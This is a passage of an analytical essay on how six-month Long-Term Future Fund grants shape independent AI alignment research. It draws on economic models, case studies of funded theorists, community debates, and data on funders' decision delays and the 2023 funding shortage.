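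AI tools may shorten both kinds of project. If they halved both average times, the chance of renewal on a six-month grant would rise to 0.77 for the quick project and 0.48 for the slow one, and the gap between them would widen slightly.

*The unintended consequences of large language models as a labor-augmenting technology* (Duede, Gross and colleagues, 2026) found a related effect in a model with no renewal dates. In the model, researchers explore an idea, learn how valuable it is, and then either drop it or develop it for as long as they like. They stop when another week on the current project would bring less value than a week spent on new ones. If large language models speed up exploration or the chores of publishing, researchers' time becomes more valuable and they leave each project less finished. If the models speed up the optional polishing instead, projects become more thorough.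 Duede and colleagues tested none of this on data. If they are right, some hurried work would appear even without a funder's deadline.

### Why a funder may insist on results

*Rationalizing risk aversion in science* (Gross and Bergstrom, 2024) offers a reason why a funder might not raise q0 despite the benefits. In its mathematical model, researchers choose how hard to work and how risky a project to attempt. The scientific community, which hands out jobs, money and prestige, can't see either choice, so it has to reward people for what they produce.

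If the community could see how hard people worked, it would do best to pay everyone who did the agreed work the same, whether or not the project succeeded, since a failure could only be bad luck. Researchers would then lose nothing by taking risks, and the community could have them take the amount of risk that advances science fastest. Gross and Bergstrom show that this works even if the community can't see how much risk researchers take, as long as it can see their effort.

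If the community can't see effort, it has to pay more for a publishable result than for no result, because equal pay would give nobody a reason to work hard. That extra reward also puts people off risky projects, which fail more often. The community would like to reward risk-taking but not laziness, and a failure could be a sign of either.

The community could make risk attractive again by paying very large rewards for major discoveries. But most people who took big risks would still end up with little, and researchers don't like gambling with their livelihoods. The community is made up of these researchers, so it settles for more even rewards and safer science.

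Gross and Bergstrom give an example in which effort e and risk r both run from 0 to 1. A project gives a publishable result with probability e(1 − r), and a publishable result is worth r on average, so expected output is e × r(1 − r). Output peaks at 0.25, when everyone works as hard as possible on projects that fail half the time. Under the rewards that researchers prefer, expected output is about 0.203, roughly a fifth lower. They proved that researchers take too little risk in the special case where effort affects only the chance of publishing. For the case where effort also improves the quality of the result, they have no general proof, but a second numerical example also shows too little risk-taking.

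A low q0 rewards publishing in the same way. LTFF grantees kept their stipend if the project failed, so the penalty for failure came at renewal. Four months in, a lazy grantee had the same empty record as an honest theorist and could describe the same sort of project.

This is awkward for the funder. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 60 of 100 grantees work hard on quick projects, 30 work hard on slow ones, and 10 do nothing but claim to have slow projects, since nobody expects early results from those. After four months, about 24 of the 30 hard workers with slow projects have no results. The funder then has 34 grantees who say they have slow projects and have no results, and 29% of them are idle, compared with 10% of all grantees. If it renews the whole group more readily, it pays more idle people and gives others a reason to stop working. To do better, it has to look closely at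 each person, and part-time managers had little time for that.

Gross and Bergstrom point out that funders with special programmes for risky research still ask applicants what their earlier grants produced. They accept that this discourages risk, but think it may be a reasonable compromise when outputs are all that anyone can check.

Their argument doesn't carry over to the LTFF perfectly. The fund could hardly offer the large prizes that might have made up for the penalty on failure, because a successful grantee could usually hope only for another stipend, perhaps at a better rate. This would make the bias towards safe work stronger than in their model. On the other hand, people who accept less than industry pay to work on alignment are probably less inclined to idle than the researchers in the model, who dislike effort and care only about rewards. Some grantees also had a mentor who could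 see what they were doing, as Adam Shimi did in his weekly hour with Evan Hubinger. If the funder can't see effort but someone it trusts can, a higher q0 should carry little risk.

As well as laziness, a funder has to consider that someone may work hard for six months and turn out to be unsuited to independent research. Gross and Bergstrom leave out this possibility by assuming that all researchers are alike, though they expect that differences between researchers would make the problem harder. For the LTFF, which funded many newcomers, doubts about suitability may well have been a more common reason than suspected laziness for refusing someone with nothing to show.

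Manso (2011), in *Motivating Innovation*, concluded that a contract meant to get people to try new things should tolerate or even reward early failure and pay for long-run success. He also considered long-term commitment, job security and prompt feedback essential. Under the best such contract, according to his summary for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Incentives for Innovation* (2008), someone who succeeds and then fails earns less than someone who fails and then succeeds, and may earn less than someone who fails twice. A renewal decision that depends on the first few months is nearly the reverse of this.

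Ederer and Manso tested the idea in a laboratory experiment in which people ran a simulated business. One group received a fixed wage, another a share of all the profits, and a third a share of the profits from the second half only. Early mistakes didn't reduce the third group's pay, and that group explored more. The experiment supports the principle, but its participants could continue however they did in the first half, whereas LTFF grantees with no early result might not have their grants renewed.

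### Different choices or different people

Researchers on short grants could end up doing mostly quick work even if the grants changed nobody's choice of project. If 100 researchers start out, half on quick projects and half on slow ones, and none of them switches, then with the renewal chances of 0.67 and 0.40, about 15 of those on quick projects and 3 of those on slow ones are still on grants after three renewals. Slow work has fallen from half of the total to less than a fifth.

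This is a selection effect. An incentive effect occurs when a theorist runs an experiment instead of doing theory because the deadline is approaching. A grantmaker who looked only at publications by researchers whose grants were renewed couldn't tell the two apart. The difference matters because under selection slow projects lose their funding, while under the incentive researchers drop them before the funder can judge them. Selection can also begin before anyone applies, if people with three-year ideas see a six-month grant and look elsewhere.

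The best evidence on the incentive comes from universities, where researchers also face a deadline. *Tenure and Research Trajectories* (Tripodi, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) followed 12,611 American academics for five years on either side of tenure, the decision that gives a professor a permanent job. On average, they published more each year until the year before tenure, then stayed near that level. In mathematics and several social sciences, where people work in smaller teams, output fell after tenure. About two-thirds of all the academics took up at least one new topic in the five years after tenure, and their papers became more likely to combine earlier work in unusual ways but less likely to be among the most cited.

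Tripodi and colleagues tracked the same people over time, so the rise before tenure isn't simply due to weaker researchers dropping out of the sample. It appeared whether people got tenure six or fourteen years after their doctorate. Researchers from similar doctoral programmes who worked in Europe or in government laboratories had no such turning point. These patterns are consistent with people responding to the incentive of tenure. But the sample contains only people who got tenure, and some may have got it because of an unusually good run just before the decision, in which case some decline was likely anyway. The shift towards novelty was also gradual, without a clear break at tenure. The researchers describe their findings as correlations, not as proof that tenure caused the changes.

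Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011), in *Incentives and Creativity*, compared biologists supported by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private American funder, with similarly accomplished scientists funded by the US government's National Institutes of Health (NIH). HHMI gave long and flexible support, while NIH grants had shorter review cycles, fixed deliverables and renewal rules that were hard on failure. They estimated that HHMI support raised the number of papers in the top 1% for citations by 96%. HHMI scientists also published 35% more papers that did worse than anything they had written before, as one would expect if they were taking more risks.

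A critique on the blog Nintil argued that the two groups of scientists weren't similar enough to begin with. Before their awards, the 73 HHMI scientists averaged 2.3 times as many top-1% papers as the 393 people in the comparison group. Azoulay and colleagues weighted the data to allow for such differences and compared changes over time, but those methods can't correct for strengths that don't show in the data. HHMI looks for people who have already had a big success, so selection probably explains part of the 96%. It is less likely to explain why the HHMI scientists also produced more failures.

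HHMI's reviews resemble the model with a high q0. Its scientists told Azoulay and colleagues that the first review was lenient and mostly checked that they had started uncertain projects, and the data confirmed that the second review depended much more on performance. But HHMI also gave longer terms and more money, so the study can't separate the effects of these from the effect of the lenient first review. Both studies also concern established academics, most of them with students and a laboratory, who had far more to fall back on than an independent researcher with a six-month stipend.

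Nintil's critique also considers the opposite advice, which comes from a mathematical model by Vilkkumaa and colleagues (2015). In the model, a funder gets the most breakthroughs by starting many projects and quickly ending those that don't look promising. The model assumes that the funder's choices don't affect which projects are available. Nintil objected that researchers design their projects around what they expect funders to support. If they propose ambitious work only when they trust they will have time to finish it, a funder that stops projects early will receive fewer ambitious proposals, and its records won't show the ones that were never made.

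## Conceptual research done on short grants

Several people on six-month stipends did slow theoretical work, although the model in the previous section predicts that they would mostly avoid it. Managers of the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) gave some of their warmest praise to theorists, and the fund kept funding them.

### Theorists who got renewed

John Wentworth works on agent foundations, the mathematical study of what it means for something to have goals and act on them. In spring 2021 the LTFF gave him $35,000 to build tools for testing his natural abstraction hypothesis. He proposes that people and trained AI systems will tend to describe the world with similar concepts, because some concepts summarize it better than others. If so, an AI system may learn roughly what people mean by their words without special training, which would make alignment easier.

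Four of the Long-Term Future Fund's six managers gave Wentworth's application the highest possible score, one scored it lower, and one gave no score. The average would have cleared the pass mark even if the fifth manager had given the lowest score. Evan Hubinger, who wrote up the grant for the fund, thought researchers could use the hypothesis to learn how AI models work internally. He didn't expect the results to change his mind much about whether alignment would be easy. Two other researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) were keen on Wentworth's work, which also counted in his favour.

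Wentworth received his first grant in late 2019 and had a few from the LTFF by 2021, when he published the guide *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency*. He expected to make about $90,000 that year, and at that rate $35,000 would have paid for a little under five months. In 2022 or early 2023 the fund gave him $180,000 for a year's work on the same theory, twice what he had expected to make in 2021.

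His guide doesn't suggest that he felt pressured by his funders. Each application took him about a day, and the answer usually came in about a month. He set his own agenda, published most of his work on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, and recommended the job to others. But he wrote the guide when money was easy to get, and he noted that the fund complained of having too few good projects to fund. By 2023 the LTFF was accepting about one application in five.

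Alex Flint's subject was even further from a quick result. He studied optimisation, knowledge and agency, and wanted to find the assumptions that AI researchers make without noticing, so that they could decide whether to keep them. Oliver Habryka recommended him for $80,000 in the July 2021 report by Bergal and colleagues, calling his work among the best that independent researchers had produced. Habryka liked how Flint's posts reduced a problem to something simpler. Sometimes he thought the simpler version left out something important, but he found even that useful because it showed where the important part was.

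Habryka also made the grant because he saw a serious risk that the field would swap its hard problems for easier ones, since researchers make progress and gain prestige more quickly on easy problems even when the results are less useful. He hoped that work like Flint's would keep attention on the core problems. So by 2021 at least one manager had noticed something close to legibility pressure and was funding work to counter it.

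Joe Collman's case is more informative because he had less to show. He worked on amplification, a family of proposals for using AI systems to help people supervise more capable ones. The LTFF had funded him in November 2019 and again in September 2020. He had found a new problem with debate, a method in which AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge, and had thought of a new way to set up the debaters.

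Adam Gleave interviewed Collman and thought the idea promising, but he couldn't assess it fully because Collman hadn't yet written it up in detail. Gleave would normally have wanted to see completed projects after several years of funding. He recommended another $35,000 anyway, since risky research may have nothing positive to show for a while, but said he would give more weight to concrete output at any future renewal.

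The fund therefore renewed Collman's grant twice for slow, speculative work, but the second renewal came with a warning. The fund had tolerated this for about twenty months. Anyone who read that report before planning the next grant period would have had a good reason to finish a write-up, and perhaps to choose a project that would yield one.

### What came before the money

Wentworth and Flint had public records before they received these grants. Wentworth wrote on LessWrong and worked on problems about agency while still employed as a data scientist. He quit in late 2018, tried several things before settling on alignment, and received his first grant about a year after his last salary. Flint had been doing independent alignment research for about a year when Habryka evaluated him, and had already published the posts that Habryka admired. Adam Shimi had also posted on the Alignment Forum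 before his grant.

Wentworth said, based on what Habryka had told him, that the fund usually wanted a newcomer to have a proposal that showed a real understanding of the alignment problem, a reference from someone the managers trusted, or online writing that showed the same understanding. Few people managed the proposal, and newcomers rarely had the reference, so he expected most of them to rely on writing. He guessed that someone with the background he had in 2018, who already knew they wanted to enter the field, would need a few months to prepare. Once the posts were up, he said, applying took trivial extra work.

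So the LTFF was not funding untested theorists in these two cases. Wentworth had already paid for the first and riskiest stage of his work himself. People without savings or an understanding employer can't easily do that, however good their ideas are. Short grants may be adequate for continuing slow, risky conceptual work, but much less useful for starting it.

Collman is a partial exception, since he had little finished output even at his third grant. His manager was willing to interview him and knew the subject well enough to judge an idea from a conversation.

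Building a public record also shaped the theory to some extent. Wentworth argued that alignment had no agreed methods or even agreed questions, so researchers had to explain their assumptions and strategy at length before others could use their work. He advised theorists to suggest experiments that might test their ideas, and to put examples first because even technical readers skip dense mathematics. He considered this part of good research as well as a condition of getting paid. His own 2021 application was for tools to test a hypothesis, which is easier to fund than a request for time to think.

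A theorist whose ideas can't yet be put into plain examples would struggle to follow that advice. Vanessa Kosoy's two-year grant is an exception, but she had strong references and MIRI was already paying half her stipend.

These cases also can't show how many people tried and failed. In the model, if 100 newcomers all chose the slow project on six-month grants, about six would remain after three renewals. Someone who read the fund's reports two years later would find those six and might conclude that short grants suit theory. The successes of Wentworth, Flint and Collman refute the claim that short grants make conceptual research impossible, but they are also what one would expect if short grants made it rare.

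The fund turned down most of the applications it received in 2022 and early 2023, and there is no public list of what those applicants proposed. Even the fund's own files have no record of people who wanted three years to work on an idea and never applied.

A researcher's first choice of direction may also outlast the grant. In 2021 Gleave described research directions as surprisingly sticky, partly because teams tend to hire people whose past work resembles theirs. He was writing about a doctoral student in machine learning, and thought there was around a 25% chance that the student wouldn't turn to safety within three years. Similarly, an independent researcher who runs small experiments for six months to secure a renewal, intending to return to theory afterwards, could end up not returning.

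### Work that nobody can recognise yet

Wentworth and Flint could at least explain what they were trying to do. Some researchers think the most valuable projects are those whose value nobody can explain in advance.

This argument came up in a long online exchange about impact markets, which are proposed systems in which investors pay for a project early and earn money if funders later decide that it did a lot of good. A person building such a market expected researchers to respond by making small, easy changes to present their projects better, without changing the research itself. The builder also thought that people who missed out on funding usually left AI safety altogether, so a flawed system was better than none.

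A researcher who had started out self-funded, received a couple of LTFF grants and then worked with MATS replied, doubting that small changes could make the most important neglected projects legible. These projects matter because they attempt a leap beyond what anyone currently understands, which also prevents outsiders from seeing their importance. Better presentation might help an evaluator follow a sensible next step in a familiar line of work, but evaluators have no standard for judging work that is unfamiliar to everyone.

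The researcher didn't think waiting a year or two would solve the problem. A funder looking back would have slightly more information but would still be comparing one guess with another, and a group of evaluators could agree and all be wrong. Even Paul Christiano, a theorist who used to lead OpenAI's alignment team, could spend two weeks on each proposal and still not provide reliable feedback in the researcher's sense. The researcher expected a small impact market to do more good than harm, and worried mainly about a large one. If it became the main source of funding, people would start to think up the sort of projects it rewarded.

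This claim is hard to test directly, because a project that nobody recognises as important can't serve as an example. It does fit what Gleave and Habryka said about particular grants, where they often struggled to judge theory on its merits. But obscurity isn't evidence of quality, since most bad theory is obscure too. A funder that relaxed its standards for every obscure proposal would mostly fund failures.

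The argument is also about projects, while managers often judged people. Hubinger said he would have funded Wentworth even without finding the project exciting. The most practical response to the argument seems to be for funders to support work they don't understand when they have good reason to trust the person doing it. This helps researchers who have already done something impressive, but not newcomers whose first idea is illegible.

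### Three years without a plan

One proposal for newcomers is to choose promising people and leave them alone for several years. People argued about this in the comments on *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*, a report by yams, Jones and colleagues. For the report, they interviewed 31 people in the field in the first half of 2024 so that MATS could prepare its trainees for existing jobs.

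One critic thought the report was narrower than its title suggested. It covered the people organisations wanted to hire, whereas the critic cared about what the alignment problem required. The critic believed that the best direct help would come from new ideas outside the accepted lines of research, and that capable newcomers needed time and freedom to look for them.

Ryan Kidd, who co-wrote the report, also had a budget to give away on Manifund. He answered that paying a bright young person for three years, with no plan and little evaluation, sounded a lot like a doctorate. Students get three to five years of support, which is long enough to try two or more risky ideas. With a relaxed supervisor they can work on almost anything, and the supervisor has an interest in their success.

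The critic thought this would work only for students who could ignore the opinions of everyone around them, including their supervisor and funder. The critic's example was the Vitalik Buterin fellowship, which pays for doctorates on the risk that AI could cause human extinction. Its reporting rules were light, with a progress report of about one page due each July. But it required a supervisor's backing and a technical specification of the research, and the critic objected that nobody can write a specification for an idea they haven't had. The critic knew something about a dozen or so of the professors on the fellowship's list, and expected about one and a half of them to be happy with a student who was really exploring.

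Another participant was a little more optimistic and could name three or four supervisors who would be suitable if they agreed at the start not to expect publications. This person understood why a student might choose a doctorate, since it was one of the few sources of steady money, but thought funding one was a very poor use of money for a funder that wanted new approaches to the core problems.

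The discussion then turned to why MIRI didn't offer young researchers a basic stipend and mentoring for one to three years. The critic, who didn't speak for MIRI, guessed that its leaders thought almost no current research was promising and didn't expect that to change soon.

Kidd raised the most substantial objection to long stipends. Even with far more money to give away on Manifund, he wasn't sure that stipends of one to three years with no questions asked would be a good use of it. Recipients might have no mentor, no useful way to tell whether they were making progress, no support and, where they needed it, no access to the most advanced AI models.

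This is a fair worry, but most of it applies equally to a six-month stipend, which doesn't come with a mentor either. A funder that picks the wrong person, though, loses six months' pay on a short grant and three years' pay on a long one, and the person loses the same amount of working time. The objection is therefore strongest against long stipends for people the funder barely knows.

It is also in some tension with the claim about illegible projects, because if nobody can recognise an important new idea, it's unclear what useful feedback a mentor could give on it. But a mentor can still help without judging the idea as a whole, for example by catching errors in a proof or pointing out that someone tried the same thing ten years ago. Hubinger gave Shimi about an hour a week, which is cheap compared with a year's stipend.

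The two sides also had different aims. The critic suggested, and Kidd agreed, that Kidd was building a practical organisation to bring people into useful work, and couldn't do this for fields that no one was funding. If training programmes prepare people for work that funders and employers already support, newcomers may turn away from theory before they apply for a grant.

### Easier problems

In December 2024, five years after his first grant, Wentworth published a much gloomier piece, *The Field of AI Alignment*. He had hoped the field would settle on good shared methods and speed up. Instead, he thought most researchers were behaving like the drunk in the joke who drops his keys in the park but searches under the streetlight because he can see better there.

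He explained this partly with two imaginary newcomers, who might have entered the field through MATS or a short grant. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it actually knows. She learns why the problem is hard, realises that she is getting nowhere and moves to governance. Bob spends his months on debate and produces some toy results, so he feels encouraged and his funders keep paying him. His progress is easy to see, although no one can easily measure whether it will help humanity survive.

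This is the selection effect from the previous section, but the renewal date matters less here. Wentworth acknowledged that someone like Alice might lose her funding because she had nothing to show. In his main version, though, she leaves because she correctly judges that she has no way forward. A two-year grant would only have postponed that decision, but it would have helped a researcher who was on the right track and needed eighteen months to prove it.

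He also described a third newcomer, Carol, who notices the hardest part of the problem, sees nowhere to start and switches within seconds to something easier. Afterwards she may say that she is making a simplifying assumption, or that her work will help with near-term AI systems, which can then solve the harder problems. Most often she doesn't think about the switch, because the people around her treat her work as useful. A permanent salary wouldn't stop her from avoiding the hardest part.

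Wentworth's remedy was about recruitment and community, and had little to do with grants. He blamed recruitment through university effective altruism clubs, which brought in fairly typical science and engineering students. He wanted people with about as much technical knowledge as a physicist a few years past the doctorate, because they had more mathematical tools to try on the hard problems. He also wanted them to have their own community, like the one he had seen at ILIAD, a conference on alignment theory.

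In this piece, Wentworth offered a theory of why researchers choose easy problems, but he didn't try to prove that they do. He linked to earlier posts for that argument and asked people to debate it there. He also acknowledged that the selection process he described would work the same way if the easy problems happened to be the right ones.

In many of the LessWrong replies to *The Field of AI Alignment*, readers attacked that missing premise. One thought Wentworth was far too confident about Alice and Bob, because theoretical objections to a method don't rule out a messy combination of methods that works well enough. An organiser of ILIAD wrote a parody in which a researcher called John dismisses work he hasn't followed closely.

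Leo Gao argued that people had once similarly dismissed neural networks as shallow pattern matching that brought nobody closer to real intelligence, and that this view had held up poorly. Wentworth replied that he could accept a field in which most work was poor, but that in alignment the poor work also spread best. Gao answered that this had been true of AI research too. Many academics disliked GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, and a paper showing how models improve with scale went almost unnoticed when it came out.

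Gao's examples suggest that specialists can overlook important experiments as well as important theory. Wentworth also conceded that interpretability, the largely experimental study of how AI models work internally, could plausibly solve the core problems if the field had about ten times as long as he expected. So even his distinction between easy and hard problems didn't exactly match the one between experiments and theory. Counting how many independent researchers do each would therefore be a poor measure of the harm he had in mind.

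Another commenter said that good work on such confused questions requires a willingness to stay confused for years, and that Einstein took about ten years to get from his first inkling of an idea to a result. Someone else pointed out that funders would find it hard to choose between people with nothing to show and then defend the choice to others, and admitted to having no solution. A third commenter noted that Einstein sent more than 14,500 letters in his lifetime and Darwin at least 7,591. Nobody in the thread knew how many of the letters were technical, but researchers can still get feedback during years when they don't publish.

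A doctoral student in physics also replied. The student was worried about AI, had a record of learning unfamiliar subjects and was willing to work for low pay under someone with big theoretical ambitions. But the student had no specific project in mind, and the only obvious route was to apply to MATS, which seemed likely to lead to research on easy problems rather than important ones. One comment can't show how common this is. Still, the student was the sort of recruit Wentworth wanted, and was hesitating before any funder had made a decision.

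About a year later, reviewers on LessWrong scored the piece in the site's review of 2024 posts. One gave it −4, saying it got checkable facts wrong, including the technical background of people at MATS, and that much of what Wentworth called streetlighting was a sensible preference for problems people could make progress on. Another gave it +4 and found the account of flinching insightful, but thought researchers with good taste could also do excellent work by following their curiosity.

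### Other reasons to choose experiments

Everyone in these arguments seems to assume that alignment research has moved from theory towards experiments, but none of them gave figures. The reviewer who scored Wentworth's piece at −4 said that the field was growing every year and that this growth included many agent foundations projects, so theory could be gaining people while its share of the field shrinks. If there has been a shift, short grants are only one of several possible causes.

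Many researchers think that powerful AI is near. For this reason, one participant in a discussion about supporting independent researchers doubted that agent foundations was still promising. The participant wouldn't have stopped a passionate theorist, or one close to a breakthrough, but didn't want to spend scarce resources on steering newcomers into the subject. Someone who expects powerful AI within a few years has good reason to drop slow, uncertain conceptual research, even with a guaranteed income.

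Experiments have also become easier to run and more rewarding. Another person in the same discussion was moving from mostly conceptual work to experiments using models no bigger than GPT-2, and within a few weeks had more questions than time to answer them. This person argued that if alignment is hard, researchers will want to understand small models first. The account involved no deadline. Having many answerable questions is a good reason to change subject, but Wentworth would call this streetlighting, or choosing problems because they are tractable.

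An older post, *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, bluntly criticized Christiano's attempt to find mathematical foundations for alignment. The writer argued that nearly all progress in deep learning had come from experiments, often with crude tricks, and expected alignment to go the same way. A reply to Wentworth argued that agent foundations researchers have few reliable signs that they are getting closer to something useful and may end up with only elegant mathematics.

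Theory had also lost its best-known supporter, MIRI, which had done more than any other organisation to promote agent foundations. A researcher MIRI had supported wrote in a reply to Wentworth that when MIRI in effect declared defeat, many people concluded that the whole approach was doomed. The researcher disagreed, and thought MIRI had made real progress but had engaged too little with earlier research and been poorly organised.

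The effect of funders' own views is harder to separate from the effect of grant length. One person who replied to Wentworth blamed the incentives around "the OpenPhil/Anthropic school of thought" about as much as the causes he had listed. A funder that believes in experiments will get experiments whether it pays for six months or five years, because it will choose people who want to run them. Wentworth similarly suspected that the head of an AI company who wants to win the race to powerful AI will adopt whichever safety theory is easiest to reconcile with racing.

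The LTFF doesn't fit this explanation well, at least in 2021. That spring it gave David Reber $3,273 to build a working demonstration of a cautious AI agent that Michael Cohen and colleagues had described mathematically. Hubinger had mixed feelings about the demonstration because he doubted that the agent's guarantees would hold in deep learning. He supported the grant partly because he expected Reber to do more theoretical work with Cohen afterwards, which he found more exciting. By July Reber had stopped working with Cohen, and the fund paid James Bernardi to take over the project.

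One way to tell these causes apart is to look at researchers who never have to apply for a renewal. Wentworth's complaint was about the large majority of the field, which includes salaried staff at companies and institutes. If salaried staff have moved towards experiments as much as independent researchers have, short grants can't be the main reason. Wentworth didn't compare the two groups, though, and his complaint was about easy problems, which aren't always experiments. Short grants could still add to the pressure on independent researchers, who may have been best placed to resist it because they have no employer telling them what to study.

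Theorists also need funders who can tell good theory from bad. The LTFF's managers included Hubinger and Gleave, who did alignment research themselves. In 2026, the fund's outgoing head doubted that full-time grantmakers would often have the confidence to back promising but unfashionable ideas. If he was right, future theorists like Wentworth may have more trouble finding a funder who understands their work than getting a long enough grant.

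## Late decisions, gaps in pay, and researchers who leave

In the renewal-date model, the funder always answers before the old grant runs out. Real funders sometimes answered months later, so a researcher could do good work, win the renewal and still go without pay for part of the year.

### How a gap opens

Before the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) could pay for a renewal, its managers had to evaluate the new application and vote on it, and a legal review could follow. The old grant ended on its scheduled date even if this process was unfinished.

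Suppose a researcher receives $35,000, the median six-month stipend, for January to June, and spends $5,000 a month on taxes and living costs. At the end of June they have $5,000 left, enough to cover July. They apply for a renewal on 1 May, and the money arrives a month after the decision. The one-month delay is a guess, because the fund's response times only cover the wait for a decision.

| Wait for a decision | New money arrives | Months without pay | Months without pay or savings |
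|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1 July | 0 | 0 |
| 2 months | 1 August | 1 | 0 |
| 3 months | 1 September | 2 | 1 |
| 4 months | 1 October | 3 | 2 |

The researcher wins the renewal in every row. A refusal after four months would do more damage, since it would arrive on 1 September, a month after the savings ran out. A careful person would start looking for a job in June or July. If they found one, the fund might approve a grant for someone who had already left.

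Applying earlier is one protection against a gap in pay. To get through a four-month wait without using savings, the researcher would have to apply on 1 February, with one month of work to show. In the renewal model, whose numbers are invented, applying this early lowers the chance of renewal from 0.67 to 0.44 for the quick project and from 0.40 to 0.33 for the slow one. So slow decisions also hurt researchers who produce legible results, and in this example hurt them more than researchers on slow projects.

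A partly made decision can also leave an applicant with a gap in pay. One October, a psychotherapist applied to the EA Infrastructure Fund, a sister fund of the LTFF, for money to treat people in the effective altruism movement for free. By his account, a manager wrote at the end of January that the fund was interested in making the grant on slightly different terms, and that lawyers still had to review it. He took this as a yes and stopped taking new clients, but in March he still had no final answer.

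Readers of his account pointed out that an expression of interest is not a commitment. One added that academics often start a project six months or more after winning the money, and that independent applicants could write a similar delay into their proposals. That suits people with income from a job or clients, but not those whose current grant is ending and who need the next one to start immediately.

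### What a median leaves out

During 2023 the LTFF promised on its application form to answer within eight weeks, and typically in four, consistent with its median response time of 29 days. But one applicant reported waiting four months, with no reply to emails, and knowing a couple of people with similar problems. A team that applied to EA Funds waited almost three months for an answer. The fund didn't reply to two of the team's emails and asked for information that was already in the application.

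The median and these accounts can both be right. Half of all applicants waited longer than the median of 29 days, which would be the same whether the slowest tenth waited six weeks or six months. Easy decisions also lower the median. If it includes desk rejections, which were about a quarter of applications, and those all took less than 29 days, then two-thirds of the applicants whom managers properly evaluated waited longer than 29 days.

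Researchers on short grants also risk a late decision at each renewal. If one decision in ten comes very late, someone who needs three renewals in two years has a 27% chance of at least one very late decision. Nobody outside the fund knows the real share of late decisions, and renewals may have been quicker than first applications, since some involved little new checking.

In early 2024 EA Funds gave newer figures for all its funds combined. The median wait was 15 days for people who had applied in the previous 30 days and 20 days for those who had applied in the previous 90. A critic objected that the first group leaves out everyone who had waited more than a month.

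The figures also included applications that were still open. If the fund counted these as decided that day, which seems likely, a steady flow of applications over 30 days would give an average wait of 15 days even if managers had decided none of them. The 90-day figure is more useful to applicants, since the same calculation would give 45 days, but it can't show a four-month wait either. EA Funds replied that leaving out the open applications changed the numbers by ten days at most, and agreed that a few very slow cases made the experience much worse for applicants in general.

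The critic asked instead for a table covering only applications at least three months old, with the 20th, 50th, 80th and 95th percentiles of response time and the share of applicants who had still heard nothing. An applicant with one month of savings needs to know the 95th percentile.

Applicants who filled in the fund's feedback form gave average ratings of 4.67 out of 5 for the process and 4.58 for the processing time. The fund couldn't immediately say what share of applicants had completed the form. It guessed that slowness caused no more than 5% of withdrawals, though an applicant can stop waiting without formally withdrawing.

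The LTFF wasn't slow by the standards of charitable funding. Caleb Parikh said he had heard similar complaints about Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and an experienced fundraiser guessed that nonprofit funders usually take three to six months. One team waited about five months for $90,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. But a charity usually has other income while it waits for a grant, and an independent researcher is often waiting for all of next year's pay.

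JJ Hepburn ran AI Safety Support, an organisation that advised people trying to enter the field, and had been through several funding applications. Hepburn argued that knowing when a decision would come mattered more than getting it quickly. An answer expected by day 30 that arrives on day 35 is worse than one expected by day 90 that arrives on day 85. Publishing a median response time may even make things worse, because someone a few days past it can't tell whether to send a reminder or wait another month, and may not want to pester the person who decides their income.

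Hepburn wanted the fund to return to fixed rounds, with a decision date so late that missing it would be embarrassing. One reply was that some of the most valuable grants need an answer within days, and that some applications take much longer to evaluate than others. Fixed rounds would keep the easy cases waiting and force the fund to reject some of the hard ones. Both points seem right, and they suggest that one fund with a single application form was trying to serve people with very different needs.

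### The shortage of 2023

In 2023 some applicants were waiting because the fund was short of money, and at least some of them didn't know it.

The LTFF received about 35 applications a month in late 2021, 69 a month in 2022 and 90 a month in early 2023. FTX collapsed in November 2022, and the LTFF raised its bar for funding at the end of that year. By the managers' ratings, the new bar would have excluded 28% of the grants they made earlier in 2022. Even so, the fund spent about $1 million a month between March and May 2023. On 3 July it had $992,870 left, or roughly one month's spending.

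The fund temporarily put on hold the lowest-rated 40% or so of the applications that had cleared even its higher bar for funding. Applicants who don't know they are on hold keep waiting and spending their savings, when a rejection would have let them start looking for a job that week.

When the fund announced the hold in its payout report, a reader asked whether it had told the applicants. The reader had just spoken to one who hadn't heard about the hold and suspected their application was affected. Another applicant then wrote that they had applied at the end of April, had emailed twice in four months, and had received no rejection or notice of a hold. A fund manager apologised for the delay and the missed emails, and said a message explaining the situation should just have arrived. Two cases don't show how many applicants the fund failed to inform, but its reply confirms that it told at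 least one of them nothing for months.

Hepburn's organisation, AI Safety Support, closed in July 2023 after running out of money while it waited for the LTFF to decide on its application for more funding. By July 2022 it had received $200,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, $200,000 from the Future Fund, which FTX's founder had financed, and $25,000 from EA Funds, according to the EA Forum's *AI Safety Support (Organisation)* page. When a reader of *Shutting down AI Safety Support* asked whether the LTFF had turned the organisation down, Hepburn replied, "No decision from LTFF. Funding wouldn't help at this point."

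A few days later Hepburn learned that the LTFF had held off because it was low on money. If the application had fallen below the fund's normal bar, the managers would already have rejected it. A few weeks before the closure, Hepburn had also talked to a donor who could have paid for a whole year. The donor hesitated mainly because the LTFF hadn't decided, and assumed that its managers had concerns and plenty of money. Hepburn couldn't correct either assumption. This is one person's account of a private conversation, but it shows how a funder's silence can hurt an applicant's chances with other donors, who may read it as doubt about the applicant.

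John Wentworth described the same change in *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now* in July 2023. For years, grantmakers had told him that they had more money than people worth funding, but within a month or two this had reversed. He said his evidence was mostly word of mouth. For instance, he had heard that Lightspeed Grants had received far more promising applications than it could fund. The LTFF replied that it could use more money.

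Other readers disagreed about when the shortage had begun and what was scarce. One thought money had been tight ever since FTX collapsed. Another had asked Open Philanthropy staff, who said they had too few qualified grantmakers to hand money out fast enough. A third counted the two funders' AI safety grants in 2022 and found 53 from Open Philanthropy, averaging about $1.3 million, and 135 from the LTFF, averaging about $38,000. This reader argued that a large grant to a well-known organisation probably takes about as much administrative effort as a small one to a stranger, so a funder short of staff will prefer the large one. If so, the field could have plenty of money overall while individuals had trouble getting any.

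Wentworth advised applicants that asking for less might improve their chances. This was probably good advice, but a smaller grant leaves people with less savings to live on when a decision is late. The researcher in the example above saves one month's costs out of $35,000 and would save nothing out of $30,000. Wentworth also thought that grants for training newcomers now made much less sense to grantmakers, and newcomers were the least likely to have another source of research income.

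### People who stopped

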